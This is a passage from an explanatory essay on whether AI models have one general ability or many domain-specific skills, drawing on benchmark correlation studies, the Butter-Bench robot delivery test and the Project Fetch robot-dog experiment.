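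Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the predictions as accurate, including for unfamiliar tasks, but gives no percentage. A percentage would also need a baseline, because if a model solves 85% of the questions in a set, always predicting success is right 85% of the time. For transfer, the most useful figure would be the predictions' accuracy on a domain that contributed nothing to the profile, compared with that of such a simple guess.

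The method has helped explain why researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether language models can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that both sides were partly right, because their tests required very different levels of reasoning. Comparisons between domains can go wrong in the same way if the tests in one domain require more reasoning than those in the other.

ADeLe rates single questions, but running a shop for a year involves thousands of connected decisions. An evaluator could still take individual decisions from the logs, rate them, and compare the agent's success with the success predicted from its profile. If an agent repeatedly did worse in supplier negotiations than on other tasks with the same ratings, that would be fairly direct evidence of a weakness specific to the domain.

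### Whether scores rise together

If one general ability accounts for most of what a model can do, models that do well on one kind of test should do well on the others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for this pattern in the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks represent economically useful work, including professional tasks and banking support. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. The economic benchmarks didn't form a separate group.

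Other studies report similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creative work in six domains, found that a single factor explains 81.5% of the variation across 83 models.

Part of this agreement comes from the calendar. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and in Zhu's data release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If two benchmarks correlate at *r*, and release date explains a share *d* of the variation in each, the correlation that remains after allowing for date is

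(r − d) / (1 − d)

With *r* = 0.79 and *d* = 0.505, this gives about 0.58, which is weaker but still substantial.

Positive correlations can also arise without any transfer. In the experiment with the four environments, training on one lowered the scores on the other three. But a company that could afford to train on all four would probably produce a model that was better at all of them. A leaderboard that included both such models and those of poorer competitors would show strong correlations between the four scores, even though training in one environment had not helped in another.

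Some of the evidence for separate skills is weak too. *APTBench* (2025) found mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. If the models compared are close in overall ability, small differences in specialization can easily produce negative correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, but the correlation for any pair of tests could rest on as few as five models. With five models, a figure that low could arise by chance even if the true correlation were 0.8.

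In a second, more informative test, Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one general score or three factors. With the prediction methods that worked best, three factors were more accurate for both the economic benchmarks and the others. The improvement was small, about 4% of the total variation in the economic scores, and with another family of methods the single score was more accurate. There seems to be some structure beyond a single general ability, but not a separate "economic" skill.

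These studies can only cover domains that have benchmarks, so the correlation between coding and, say, running a café could be much lower than 0.79.

### Passing the butter

Andon Labs has tested language models in a domain much further from coding. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a model controls a small wheeled robot that has to deliver butter to someone in an office. The model looks at camera images and a map, sends messages, and gives commands such as "drive" or "navigate to this point". It doesn't have to control motors or grip anything. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand controlled the robot with the same tools through a web page.

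| Task | Average of six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 40% | 100% |

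Overall, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people. The models had no single weakness in common. Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively identified the right bag, turned the robot to get a better look, became disoriented and gave up. Grok 4 identified the bag more often than any other model, but in one run it drove away six seconds after announcing the delivery. Opus 4.1 scored 60% on route planning, but the team judged that this was mostly luck, because failed attempts happened to push the robot around a corner.

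People did so well with the same controls that the models' low scores are unlikely to be due to impossible tasks. The interface was also designed for the models. *Butter-Bench* is therefore better evidence of a real gap than a low score without a human baseline would be, although the models tested are now a year or more old.

The test also included Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics. It succeeded 8 times out of 30 (27%), compared with 12 out of 30 (40%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't seem to improve practical intelligence much, but a gap this small could easily be chance. Google also hasn't said which model it trained to make Gemini ER 1.5, whose speed suggests the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The robotics training could have improved a weaker model without bringing it up to the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

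A later robot experiment shows that coding ability carries over well to tasks that can be done by writing code. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to connect to a robot dog's sensors, write software to steer it, detect a beach ball and bring the ball back. It finished four of the steps in under ten minutes, while two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics expertise had taken about three hours and six hours. Opus 4.1 had been unable to do the work alone in August 2025. Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills. If that is right, the result is a real case of transfer.

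Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the ball back reliably. It could position the dog behind the ball, but its program controlled the push badly. The human teams' programs had also failed at this. After some practice, people could do it by hand, watching where the ball rolled and correcting each push. Ilie and colleagues think that current models could probably manage it with more time and a better harness.

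### One general ability or many skills

The main evidence for one general ability comes from comparing models. A model that beats another on most benchmarks will usually beat it on the next one, and Opus 4.7's improvement with the robot dog suggests that general progress can reach domains nobody trained for. But the same model can perform very unevenly across domains, which is the main evidence for separate skills. The best models of 2025 could solve mathematics problems that take people an hour, but couldn't notice that the person waiting for the butter had moved.

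These findings are compatible, since every model can improve in every domain and still be far worse at some than at others. A shop owner choosing between two agents can therefore use general benchmarks to make a first guess, although Opus 4.8 beat its predecessor almost everywhere and still ran a worse vending business. To judge whether any agent is good enough, the owner needs results from tests of shopkeeping.

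The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's other scores predict a 70% success rate on a set of shop tasks, and that such predictions are typically off by 15 percentage points. The agent then succeeds at 8 of 20 tasks, or 40%, with a standard error of about 11 points. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives

(70 / 15² + 40 / 11²) / (1 / 15² + 1 / 11²) ≈ 50%

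The 20 trials count for more than the prediction because they are more precise, but the prediction still raises the estimate by ten points. The result applies only to tasks about as hard as those 20. If those were mostly easy, like the first Odoo scenarios, the evaluator would have to repeat the exercise with harder tasks before trusting the agent with the whole shop.
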